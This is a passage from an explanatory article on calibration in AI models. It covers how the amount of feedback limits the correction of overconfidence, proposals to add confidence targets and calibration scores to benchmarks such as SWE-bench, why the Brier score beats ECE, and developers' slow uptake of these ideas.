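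Whether a system's overconfidence can be corrected depends largely on how quickly it finds out that it was wrong. A system that writes and tests programs all day soon builds up a record of its mistakes, though a model whose parameters no longer change can use that record only if someone gives it access. Other decisions provide far less feedback. If a system believes that a certain kind of plan works 99% of the time, but the true figure is 90%, there is a 12% chance that it will see no failures in 20 attempts. For a decision that comes up only once, the system has no record and has to rely on how well it judged other things.

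The closest available evidence on that last case comes from the results on unfamiliar subjects, where calibration carried over only in part. The model was small, though, and a much more capable one might do better. The optimists have the better argument about routine work with quick feedback. But ability alone seems a poor guarantee of calibration in rare, irreversible decisions, and someone would need to test for it directly.

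### Making calibration part of the test

Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence targets to tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, where models try to fix bugs in real software. They expect a new hallucination test to have little effect while the main tests still reward guessing. Search tools don't remove the problem, since these tests still reward guessing whenever a search fails to find the answer. A version of their argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

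Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a compatible proposal that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, that leaderboards should add a column for it, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw in a paper's method. This would be easy for most tests of short answers, mathematics or programming, because the testers already decide whether each answer is right and would only have to record the model's confidence as well. The Brier score would be better for the new column than ECE, because a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

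Few developers have taken up either idea. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4, but the nine more recent reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked leave it out, and Humanity's Last Exam is still an exception among major benchmarks in measuring it. Confidence targets have had more influence on research into training. Chee Heng Tan and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 that build rewards from them. Companies have a commercial reason to hesitate, since the first to train its models to hold back when unsure would fall on any leaderboard that counts only right answers.
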